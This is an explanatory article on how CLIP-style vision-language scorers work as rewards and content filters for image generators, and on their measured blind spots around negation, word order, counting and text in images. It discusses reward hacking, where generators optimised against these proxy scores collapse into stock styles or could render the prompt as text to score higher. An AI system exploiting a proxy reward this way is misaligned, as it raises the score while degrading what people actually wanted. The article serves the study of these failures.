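# Contrastive vision-language models as reward functions and content filters, and how they fail

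## What a CLIP score measures, and the scorers built on it

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP takes any image and any sentence and returns one number for how well they match. OpenAI's researchers used that number mainly to sort photographs into categories. Others soon used it to check whether a text-to-image model had drawn what the prompt described, and then to train such models and filter their output.

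A scorer is any model that assigns a single number to an image, or to an image and its prompt. Many scorers used for image generation are CLIP with small changes, but others that usually appear beside them in tables work quite differently. How useful a score is depends on how it is produced, which for CLIP-based scorers depends on how CLIP was trained.

### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, set out the design. An image encoder turns pixels into a vector and a text encoder turns words into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in one of the smaller versions). Such a vector is an embedding. The measure of match is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

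cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

OpenAI's team trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict each caption word by word, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its whole caption. This task requires embeddings with only enough detail to tell each pair from the others in the batch, which probably causes some of the score's weaknesses.

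A batch held 32,768 pairs. The encoders produce that many image vectors xᵢ and text vectors yⱼ, and the cosines between all of them fill a table of about a billion cells. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Training raises the diagonal cells relative to the rest by minimising this loss for each image's row:

L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction in brackets is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image i, out of all N captions. A second term, computed over the columns, uses the probability of the correct image given a caption. The full loss is the average of these two terms.

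The temperature τ sets how sharply a difference in cosine turns into a difference in probability. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, which multiplies every cosine by about 14, and let training adjust it. They capped the multiplier at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. The multiplier reached that cap in the released CLIP.

A photograph might have cosines of 0.30 and 0.27 with two candidate captions. CLIP multiplies these by 100, so the odds between the captions are exp(30 − 27), or about 20 to 1, and the first caption gets a probability of 95%. At the temperature used at the start of training, the same cosines would have given odds of only 1.5 to 1. A gap of 0.03 can therefore decide a classification, and anyone who reads raw cosines without the multiplier will underestimate its effect.

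Adding 0.2 to every cosine in the table does not change the loss, because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor. Training therefore shapes the differences between scores but does not fix their overall level, so anyone setting a threshold has to look at real scores first.

### Why the scores crowd into a narrow band

Real scores fall in a small part of the range from −1 to 1. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues never observed a negative cosine between an image and a text in *CLIPScore* (2021), and their values generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4.

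The cause is that CLIP places images and texts in two completely separate regions of the shared embedding space. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed this by plotting the embeddings, and named it the modality gap. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the centres of the image and text embeddings were 0.82 apart, with the embeddings themselves on a sphere of radius 1. Each cluster is also tight, with an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions, whereas vectors spread evenly over the sphere would average zero.

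These figures allow a rough estimate of what an unrelated picture and caption score. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine within a large set equals the squared length of the set's mean, and the average cosine across two sets equals the dot product of their means. If c is the average cosine between pictures and captions, then 0.82² = 0.47 + 0.51 − 2c, so c is about 0.15. A mismatched pair therefore scores around 0.15, and a good match rarely scores above 0.4. Two captions picked at random are, on average, closer to each other than a photograph is to its own description. A score of 0.31 doesn't mean a 31% match, and a few hundredths can cover a good part of the distance between a poor match and a good one.

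Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues trace it to the state of the networks before training. An encoder with random weights produces embeddings that lie in a narrow cone (in an untrained ResNet, a common image network, the average cosine between two embeddings is 0.99). The two encoders start with different cones, and contrastive training keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, because a simulation that removed the separate cones and other suspected causes still ended with a gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs and too little training.

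Closing the gap after training does not clearly help. Researchers have tried shifting one modality's embeddings towards the other's and deleting the few dimensions that drive the separation, but both methods reportedly can reduce performance on other tasks. Liang and colleagues found that widening the gap could improve CLIP's classification. Models of this type still often show a pronounced gap, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), so users have to work within the narrow band of scores.

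### Scorers made from CLIP

CLIPScore is the cosine with a cosmetic change:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos, 0)

The factor of 2.5 stretches the usual range to about 0 to 1. It does not change the ranking of any two positive scores (the captions in the example above score 0.75 and 0.675). Hessel and colleagues designed the score to grade machine-written captions without human captions for comparison. On a set of 17,000 expert ratings, its rank correlation with human judgement was 0.512, against 0.501 for the best competing metric, which needed several human captions for each image.

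Image-generation researchers calculate the score in the same way, but they keep the prompt fixed and vary the image. The good results on captions don't automatically carry over to this use. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a human ranking of six image generators with a ranking by average CLIP score, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 came fourth in the human ranking but first by CLIP score.

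The LAION aesthetic predictor doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how LAION, the group behind the LAION-5B collection of web images and captions, trained small models to predict how much people like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The current version is a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's image embedding. LAION trained it on ratings of 176,000 AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and about 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site. Some deeper networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but the team kept the linear model because its top-ranked images looked best to them. The predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so an attractive image can score highly even when it shows the wrong thing.

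PickScore and HPSv2 are preference scorers, meaning that their training data are people's choices between images. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application where a user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. They then fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 583,747 such judgements. The score keeps CLIP's form, with T as the multiplier:

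s(prompt, image) = T × (text embedding · image embedding)

For two images with scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that the user prefers the first is

p̂₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

and the loss is Σ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log p̂ᵢ), where p is (1, 0) if the user chose the first image, (0, 1) if the second and (½, ½) for a tie. With a clear choice this reduces to −log p̂ for the chosen image, so the loss falls as that image's score pulls ahead. It is the contrastive loss cut down to one prompt and two images. If T stays near 100, a lead of 0.03 in cosine again means odds of 20 to 1. The fine-tuning took under an hour on eight graphics processors, so most of what PickScore can pick out in an image presumably comes from the original CLIP.

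PickScore predicted held-out user choices with 70.5% accuracy, on a measure that gives half credit for some ties. Unmodified CLIP scored 60.8%, and random guessing 56.8%. Human annotators scored 68.0%, though they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) used the same loss on different data in *Human Preference Score v2*. Their 798,090 choices come from hired annotators, who compared the outputs of nine generators and some real photographs. The researchers also used ChatGPT to remove style words from the prompts, because the same few appear in so many user-written prompts (about 15% of those in their source named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski). The choices of their scorer, HPSv2, matched the annotators' in 83.3% of test comparisons, while one annotator agreed with another in 78.1%.

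The aesthetic predictor beat plain CLIP on the HPSv2 test set, 76.8% to 65.1%, even though only CLIP has access to the prompt. On PickScore's data the order reversed, and the aesthetic predictor was no better than chance. The likely reason is that the HPSv2 test set compares strong generators with weak ones, so the preferred image can often be identified without the prompt, whereas PickScore's users were choosing between outputs of broadly similar quality. "Human preference" therefore depends on who chose and between which images, and is not a single quantity that all the scorers approximate.

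HPSv2 scores also fall in a narrow band. Wu and colleagues report them as cosines times 100. On animation prompts, their benchmark scores range from 23.3 for GLIDE, an early OpenAI generator, to 28.2 for the best model tested, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 are 0.22 apart. If two single images differed by 0.22, a multiplier of 100 on the cosine would give odds of about 1.25 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring one. A difference of 4.9, the full spread, would give odds of more than 130 to 1. Other papers print the same kind of score as 0.27 rather than 27, so the units need checking before scores are compared.

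### Scorers often grouped with them

Every CLIP-based scorer that uses the prompt combines text and image only in a final dot product. The scorers below combine them earlier.

ImageReward builds on BLIP, another vision-language model. Xu and colleagues combine BLIP's image and text features through cross-attention, which lets the features of one depend on those of the other, and a small network turns the result into a score. Unlike a cosine, this score has no fixed range (average scores for different generators ran from about −1.2 to 0.3). The loss is −log σ(f(better) − f(worse)), where f is the score and σ is the logistic function, and it is algebraically identical to PickScore's for a clear choice. Xu and colleagues chose BLIP over CLIP because it predicted preferences slightly better with the same training data (65.1% against 63.0%). A result about cosine scores therefore need not hold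 for ImageReward, although *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) puts CLIP-based and BLIP-based scorers in one class, which is reasonable for some purposes.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a generative model that takes in images and text and writes answers. A small network on top of its features outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single score, to allow for pairs on which annotators disagree. On the paper's new test set, a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same data reached 63.5% accuracy, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL 66.3% and the 7-billion-parameter version 76.9%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the larger model, not only from replacing CLIP. On the older HPSv2 test set, the advantage over CLIP was only about three points.

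VQAScore needs no preference data. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) turn the prompt into a question, such as "Does this figure show 'the moon is over the cow'?", and use the probability that a generative model answers "Yes" as the score. A generative model used this way is a multimodal judge. Lin and colleagues' own version contains a CLIP image encoder, but a language model processes the encoder's output together with the question, and the score doesn't use cosine similarity. They designed VQAScore for prompts with relations and counts, where CLIP does badly.

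| Scorer | Underlying model | Uses the prompt | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP, unchanged | Yes | Cosine × 2.5 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP image encoder, unchanged | No | Weighted sum of the image embedding |
| PickScore | CLIP, fine-tuned on app users' choices | Yes | Scaled dot product |
| HPSv2 | CLIP, fine-tuned on annotators' choices | Yes | Scaled dot product |
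| ImageReward | BLIP, fine-tuned on expert rankings | Yes | Small network after cross-attention |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned on preference pairs | Yes | Small network on the model's features |
| VQAScore | Visual question-answering model | Yes | Probability of the answer "Yes" |

Contrastive encoders have improved too. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual encoder from Google DeepMind, beats its predecessor at every model size in classification and retrieval. But image-generation research has been slow to move on from older scorers. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still uses CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore as rewards for a current generator.

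### Four uses, and the trouble with a proxy

When the score is a training reward, an optimisation method uses it to make a generator's higher-scoring images more likely. A scorer can also choose among outputs without changing the generator, by picking the best of several images. *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead scores half-finished images to decide when to back up and try another path. In data selection, the score determines which web images a future model trains on. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that the two billion image-text pairs in LAION-2B were filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. The first Stable Diffusion trained on images with a predicted aesthetic score of 5 or more. As a content filter, a classifier on top of CLIP embeddings blocks a prompt, an image or a training example once its score for unsafe content crosses a threshold.

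In each case the score stands in for something that nobody can compute directly, such as whether people would like the picture or whether it is fit to show. When an optimiser pushes up such a score in place of the quality people want, the score is a proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while that quality falls. Hong and colleagues similarly define it as the result of optimising an imperfect proxy at the expense of the true objective.

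A preference scorer that is right 70% of the time misjudges three pairs in ten. When it is used to compare two generators over thousands of prompts, many of those mistakes may cancel out. Optimising a generator against the scorer stops them from cancelling, because the generator moves towards whatever scores well, including images that score well by mistake.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CLIP score alone and raised its average from 0.225 to 0.343, a very large rise for a score that tops out near 0.4. If two single images differed by that much, CLIP's own multiplier would turn the gap into odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring one. The average alone doesn't show how much of the rise comes from better agreement with the prompt and how much from a style that CLIP happens to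 score highly. When the researchers used preference scorers as the reward, generators collapsed into recurring styles, colours and visual templates as the score went up.

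## Testing what a scorer can and cannot see

Before anyone trains a generator on a score, they need to know which differences between images change that score. The usual check is a pair of options that differ in one respect, where one is right and the other wrong. A scorer that misses the difference will put the right one first about half the time. (Distorted bodies and uneven scores across demographic groups call for other kinds of test.)

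A test pair can change the caption and keep the image, or change the image and keep the caption. Winoground, a 2022 test set, does both. Each of its 400 cases combines two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Most later tests change only the caption, because captions are easy to edit. A reward function instead compares images for a fixed prompt, so caption tests show what the encoders miss but give only indirect evidence of how the reward will rank a generator's images.

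### Word order, attributes and positions

Winoground is too small to show which kinds of relation models fail on, and some of its cases also need common sense or knowledge of the world. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a test with more than 50,000 cases built from annotated photographs. Each case has a true caption and a false one with two parts swapped. "The horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse", and "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door".

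CLIP scored the true caption higher in 61% of cases with verbs, 56% with spatial relations and 62% with attributes, where guessing gives 50%. These results are worse than they look because many of the false captions are absurd, and a language model could reject them without the image. BLIP, the model ImageReward is built on, reached 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs, and it gave a caption saying the grass is eating the horse a probability of 81%.

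The likely cause is the training task. Hardly any of the other captions in a batch contain the same words in a different order, so a model can usually match an image to its caption just by detecting a horse and some grass. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether image search also works without word order by shuffling the words of every caption in two standard datasets, and most models found the right images almost as well as before. A good result on image search is therefore no evidence that a scorer is sensitive to word order.

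There is also a mathematical version of this explanation. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, show that a score trained to separate true captions from randomly drawn ones tends towards

log [ p(caption | image) / p(caption) ]

which is how much likelier the caption becomes once the image is known. They describe this as a measure of topic association, which can rank an accurate and an inaccurate caption on the same topic equally. Their own scorer is a small layer on top of a generative model, not a pair of encoders, but CLIP's loss uses random alternatives in the same way.

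Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on the swapped captions, and also added very similar images to each batch. Their fine-tuned model, NegCLIP, scores 81% on ARO's relations and 71% on its attributes, against 63% for CLIP on both in a later replication. But the improvement doesn't carry over well to pairs made in a different way. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured 21.8% for NegCLIP and 22.2% for CLIP on a four-way test with rendered shapes, where guessing gives 25%. Anyone considering a repaired encoder should test it on pairs unlike those in its training data.

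Position is the weakest of these areas. Kang and colleagues also ran WhatsUp, a test in which the four captions differ only in where an object is, such as on, under, left or right of another. CLIP scored 31.9%, NegCLIP 33.2% and SigLIP, a newer contrastive model, 26.0%. On two larger sets with two caption options per photograph, all of these models scored between 46% and 52%. A generator can hardly learn to place objects correctly from a reward built on such an encoder.

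### Negation

For negation, a suitable pair is "a street with a dog" and "a street with no dog". Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built the largest test of this kind, NegBench, with 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice part, a model must match an image to one of four descriptions that differ in what they affirm or deny. The best score by any contrastive model tested was CLIP's 39% on one set of photographs, compared with 25% for guessing. SigLIP and larger versions of CLIP did no better.

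Accuracy by question type is more informative than the average. On another set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly in 82% of cases when the right description said something was present, but in only 3% when it said something was absent. The 3% is far below chance, so the errors must be systematic. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The right answer is "this image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong answers is "this image does not include a dog". If the encoder ignores the "not", the wrong answer amounts to "dog", which matches the picture. A reward function with this fault would favour images with people in them for the prompt "a beach with no people".

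Alhamoud and colleagues plotted CLIP's text embeddings and found that those of affirmed and negated captions for the same object overlap. This is partly because the training data contain few examples of negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a figure of at most 0.7% of pretraining captions.

Alhamoud and colleagues raised CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy from 39.2% to 54.4% by fine-tuning it on tens of millions of synthetic captions with negation. The same fine-tuning raised NegCLIP's accuracy from 28.6% to 56.2%. But the CLIP version with the best multiple-choice result put the right image among the top five in only 54.2% of ordinary image searches, compared with 58.8% for CLIP fine-tuned on the original captions, without negation. ConCLIP, an earlier attempt to fix CLIP's handling of negation, had learned a shortcut. It separates negated captions from affirmative ones but gives nearly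 all negated captions the same embedding, regardless of which object they negate.

Work from 2026 is more encouraging but hasn't settled the matter. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports large gains on two kinds of negation from fine-tuning the front layers of the text encoder, with no loss in general image search. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation, and shows that shifting embeddings along it makes CLIP respond to "no" without any fine-tuning. It also argues that search-based tests, which many of the repairs rely on, cannot reliably show whether a model handles negation. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still calls the problem unresolved, and new remedies were still appearing in October, when *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) proposed one that needs no training.

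### Whether one vector and one cosine can be enough

All these repairs are based on the assumption that the fault lies in the training. Kang and colleagues argue that it lies in the design, because no model that encodes each image and each text as a single vector and compares the vectors by cosine similarity can correctly represent ordinary content together with attributes, positions or negation.

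Their argument about attributes starts from an image of two objects, x and y. Its embedding should be close to the embeddings of x and y and far from those of everything else. The best place for it is then halfway between the two:

i(x, y) = (i(x) + i(y)) / ‖i(x) + i(y)‖

where i( ) stands for an image embedding. An attribute such as "red" should change an object's embedding only a little, because a red car is still mostly a car. Kang and colleagues model the change as a small step towards the text embedding of the attribute, t(a):

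i(x with a) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a)

Here δ is a small number and p is the size of the step. For an image in which x has attribute a and y has attribute b, the two formulas together give

i(x with a, y with b) = [ (1 − δ)(i(x) + i(y)) + p t(a) + q t(b) ] / 2

The right-hand side does not depend on which object has which attribute. An image of a red car with a black ball therefore gets the same embedding as one of a black car with a red ball, so any caption scores the same against both.

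In the argument about negation, "no dog" has to be less similar to "dog" than any other text is. Its vector must then point in exactly the opposite direction from the vector for "dog", and the same holds for "no cat" and "cat". Reversing two vectors leaves the cosine between them unchanged, so "no dog" and "no cat" are exactly as similar as "dog" and "cat". The two negations should be much more similar than that, because nearly every image fits both.

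The argument about attributes is weakest in its reliance on the halfway position. To represent content correctly, the image only has to be closer to "car" and "ball" than to other words, so a small extra component in the embedding could record which colour belongs to which object. The proof rules this out by placing every embedding at the exact optimum. Kang and colleagues show that their result holds when random noise is added, but a component that depends on the pairing isn't random. The argument about negation also sets a very strict standard, since a scorer could be useful without making "no dog" the least similar of all texts to "dog".

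There is direct evidence that CLIP's embeddings contain such a component. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) rendered scenes with two objects and trained linear classifiers to identify properties such as the colour of the cube from the embedding alone. On combinations absent from the training data, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for texts, compared with 12% for guessing. Yet when the researchers compared images with true and swapped captions by cosine similarity, CLIP was right only 58% of the time. Both embeddings contain the information, but the two encoders store it differently, so cosine similarity cannot match it.

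They then learned a single matrix A from swapped captions and left both encoders as they were:

score = image embedding · (A × text embedding)

The matrix raised the accuracy from 58% to 95%. The scorer still uses one vector for the image, one for the text and one dot product, so a scorer of this kind can bind attributes to objects, at least for two objects in simple scenes, contrary to the claim that none can. The matrix helped less on photographs. Accuracy on ARO's relations rose from 63% to 82%, but on its attributes only from 63% to 69%, and the classification of single objects became slightly worse. There does seem to be a limit in crowded scenes, because the accuracy of the image classifiers fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

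In Alhamoud and colleagues' plots, a sentence encoder trained only on text separates negated from affirmed captions while keeping the objects apart. That encoder also produces a single vector, so one vector can represent negation. It is less clear whether one cosine can reliably match that vector to images, since the best fine-tuned models still get more than four in ten questions wrong.

Kang and colleagues replace the single cosine with one for each pair of word and image patch, then feed the resulting grid to a small network. This raised the WhatsUp result from 30.5% to 63.7%, though part of the gain may come from the network's training, which included deliberately difficult wrong captions.

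Training probably explains more of the failures than geometry does. This makes little difference to someone choosing a reward today, because PickScore and HPSv2 started from ordinary CLIP models, not the repaired ones.

### Long prompts and written words

CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), including two that mark the beginning and end. Most software drops the rest without warning. Two prompts that match up to the limit therefore have identical embeddings, and an image's score doesn't fall if it omits details that appear only after the limit. A quick test is to change an important detail near the end of a typical prompt and score the same image again. If the score is identical to the last digit, the encoder never received that part.

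PickScore and HPSv2 inherit the limit from CLIP. CLIP probably makes good use of even less text than the limit allows, because most captions in its training data were short. Long-CLIP (2024), which introduces a variant that reads 248 tokens, reports that the original CLIP gained little from text beyond about the first 20 tokens. Splitting a long prompt into sentences and averaging their scores avoids the cut-off, but the average doesn't reflect relations between sentences, such as whether the man in the second sentence is the one with the red hat in the first.

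Typographic confusion is the opposite fault: the encoder gives too much weight to text in an image. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. Web captions often repeat words visible in the image, so CLIP can easily find the right caption during training by reading those words. The *Parrot Captions* study found such captions throughout the web data used to train these models.

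One way to test whether a scorer responds to written text is to score the same photograph with and without a label against the word on the label. For a scorer used as a reward, a more useful and stricter test compares an image of the whole prompt printed on a blank background with a decent but imperfect picture of what the prompt describes. If the printed prompt scores higher, a generator can raise its reward by rendering the prompt as text instead of depicting it.

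### Counting, and the TIA2 benchmark

Of the weaknesses listed here, only counting has a large test that compares images for a fixed prompt, as a reward function does. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) built TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment), a collection of 27,500 images, by generating 50 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 for each of 550 prompts. Of these, 150 are counting prompts, with one to six objects of a kind ("four deer"), 300 combine two objects ("a deer and a truck") and 100 are mixed prompts from other collections. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and a majority accepted 42% of the images.

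The researchers then measured how well each scorer separates the accepted images from the rejected ones. Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted image scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one for the same prompt. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Scorer | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
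| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

CLIP does best on the prompts with two objects, where it only has to register what is present, and worst on counting. BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, is scored here by cosine similarity without any preference data. Training on people's choices clearly helps, and PickScore averages 0.731 on counting, but its results vary widely with the number requested. Kim and colleagues also report the result for every object and number. Averaging those over the objects gives PickScore about 0.87 for prompts that ask for two of something and about 0.59 for prompts that ask for six. CLIP falls from about 0.69 to 0.57. For teddy bears, PickScore falls from 0.99 at two to 0.54 at six, barely better than chance. A user could learn very little from the 0.731 about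 what happens when a generator trains on prompts with larger numbers.

TextNorm, in the last row, is Kim and colleagues' remedy. It compares the score for the prompt with the scores of the same image for similar but wrong prompts:

TextNorm(x₀, y) = exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) / [ exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ, y)/τ) ]

Here r is the original scorer, y the image, x₀ the prompt and τ a temperature. The xⱼ are wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" and "three cats" when the prompt is "two dogs". A simple rule can produce them for counting prompts, and Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 for more complicated ones. The formula has the same form as CLIP's training loss, except that the alternatives are close to the prompt instead of random.

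Two images from the paper show the effect. For the prompt "a deer and an orange", one has a CLIP score of 0.385 and the other 0.301. The best of four alternative prompts for the first image, "a deer and two oranges", scores 0.368. For the second image, "an orange-like deer" scores 0.321 and "a deer" 0.314, so both fit better than the prompt, which the raw score of 0.301 alone doesn't show. If τ is 0.01, which corresponds to CLIP's multiplier of 100, TextNorm turns the original scores of 0.385 and 0.301 into 0.82 and 0.07.

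The table overstates the benefit of this comparison, because the TextNorm row also combines two scorers, PickScore and ImageReward. For the counting and mixed prompts, it subtracts a penalty where they disagree. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of each step over all prompts. PickScore alone has an AUROC of 0.764. Adding the similar but wrong prompts raises it to 0.780, and then adding ImageReward raises it to 0.822, so most of the gain comes from combining scorers. The choice of wrong prompts matters a great deal, since random ones lowered the AUROC to 0.641. The researchers also lightly tuned the temperature and the penalty on the benchmark itself, so the gain on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

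The gain carried over to training. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on its own highest-scoring images, using either TextNorm or an alternative to score them. Annotators chose TextNorm's results as the better match with the prompt about twice as often as the alternatives', and the images looked about as good. With reinforcement learning, a stronger form of optimisation, the match improved even more but the images looked worse. Kim and colleagues suspect the images looked worse because their annotators had judged mainly the match with the prompt.

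TIA2 is partly dated because it uses images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was so bad at some tasks that the benchmark cannot test scorers on them. For example, annotators accepted only 0.4% of the 500 images for prompts that asked for written text.

### Penalties for detail

The checks so far look for images that score too high, but a scorer can also rate good images too low. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*. They had a language model expand 800 short prompts with suitable detail about style, light and background, then generated images from both versions with six generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1-dev. The images from the expanded prompts were richer, and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, rated them higher for all six generators, but CLIP, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward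 all rated them lower for every generator.

The researchers explain this by an approximation from information theory:

CLIP score ≈ I(v; t) / √( I(t) × [ I(v; t) + I(v|t) ] )

I(v; t) is the information that image and text share, I(t) is the information in the text, and I(v|t) is the information in the image beyond the text. Extra detail increases I(v|t), which appears only in the denominator, so the score falls even though the image still shows everything in the prompt. This is more an analogy than a derivation, because nothing in CLIP's training makes the cosine equal this ratio, but it fits the idea that an embedding of fixed length is shared among everything in the picture.

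The size of the effect varies a lot. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average CLIP score fell from 0.336 to 0.309. With CLIP's multiplier, a difference that large between two single images would give odds of about 15 to 1 against the richer one. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, PickScore fell from 22.034 to 22.012 and HPSv2 from 0.277 to 0.276, which correspond to odds of about 1.02 to 1 and 1.1 to 1. These differences are so small that it is more accurate to say that preference scorers don't reward added detail from modern generators than that they mark it down. The differences could still matter in training, because an optimiser responds to small differences if they are consistent.

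Ba and colleagues ranked the richer images above the plainer ones by construction, without asking people to compare them, so the richer images may not be better. In a sample of 1,000 items, experts found that 95% of the images met the requirements, but they were checking for errors and did not report which images they preferred.

Their replacement, the ICT (image-contained-text) score, stops rewarding the match with the prompt once it is good enough. The training labels for ordinary images are

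C = min( CLIP score / θ, 1 )

where θ is the threshold for a sufficient match, and the richer images get a label of 1. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these labels placed the richer image above an image that a user had preferred in 100% of test pairs, against 75.4% for PickScore. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels in its training data follow the same ordering. On pairs where users had actually chosen between two images, the ICT model agreed with them 64.7% of the time and PickScore 74.8%.

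A human evaluation gives the idea some support. Ten annotators compared images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo before and after training. They preferred the version trained on ICT in 56.2% of comparisons, and the version trained on a second scorer from the same paper, which rates the image without the prompt, in 70.9%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewarding appearance separately rather than from capping the match score.

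### Why agreement with people does not make a score safe to optimise

A scorer could do reasonably well on all these checks and still be a bad training reward. Ba and colleagues measured how often each scorer ranked image pairs correctly and then trained the same generator on each one, so ranking accuracy can be compared directly with training results. They tested the trained generators with GenEval, an automatic test of whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. Before training, the generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, scored 0.69.

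| Reward | Accuracy on image pairs | GenEval after training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | 0.13 |
| ImageReward | 63.8% | 0.70 |
| HPSv2 | 72.9% | 0.69 |
| PickScore | 79.0% | 0.66 |

CLIP and ImageReward are only 3.5 points apart in accuracy, yet the generator collapsed under CLIP and was unharmed by ImageReward. PickScore was the most accurate of the four but did more damage than ImageReward or HPSv2, mostly to colours. Differences of a few hundredths could be chance, and GenEval doesn't measure beauty, which PickScore partly rewards. Still, nobody could have predicted the GenEval scores in the last column from the accuracies in the column before it.

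Li and colleagues found the same with their scorer, which is built on a generative model. They trained two versions on different halves of their data. The two were level on a standard benchmark but 6.4 points apart at detecting false statements about an image. When they used their scorers to pick the best of 16 answers, the benchmark ranking did not predict which scorer would pick well.

Benchmarks and optimisers expose a scorer to different images. Suppose an otherwise excellent scorer greatly overrates one image in a hundred. On a benchmark of random pairs, this lowers its accuracy by about one percentage point. If the scorer is instead used to choose the best of 16 images, the chance that at least one of them is overrated, and therefore wins, is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%. With 256 images, it is 92%. Kim and colleagues saw something like this with BLIP-2, whose chosen images got worse as they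 increased the pool from 16 to 256.

A more useful test than average agreement is therefore to sample a large pool of images from the generator before training it and have people inspect the ones that score highest. Even this test covers only images the generator can already produce. Training changes the generator, so images that were too rare to appear in any test can become its normal output.

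## Turning the score into a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that earn high rewards become more likely. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, and a CLIP score is a tempting substitute because it needs only a sentence and a picture. Simulated robots are the simplest case because anyone can see whether the robot did what the sentence described.

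### A robot rewarded by CLIP

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to take up poses from one-sentence descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". At each moment the simulator draws the robot, and the reward for the state s is

R(s) = cos(image embedding of s, text embedding of the task)

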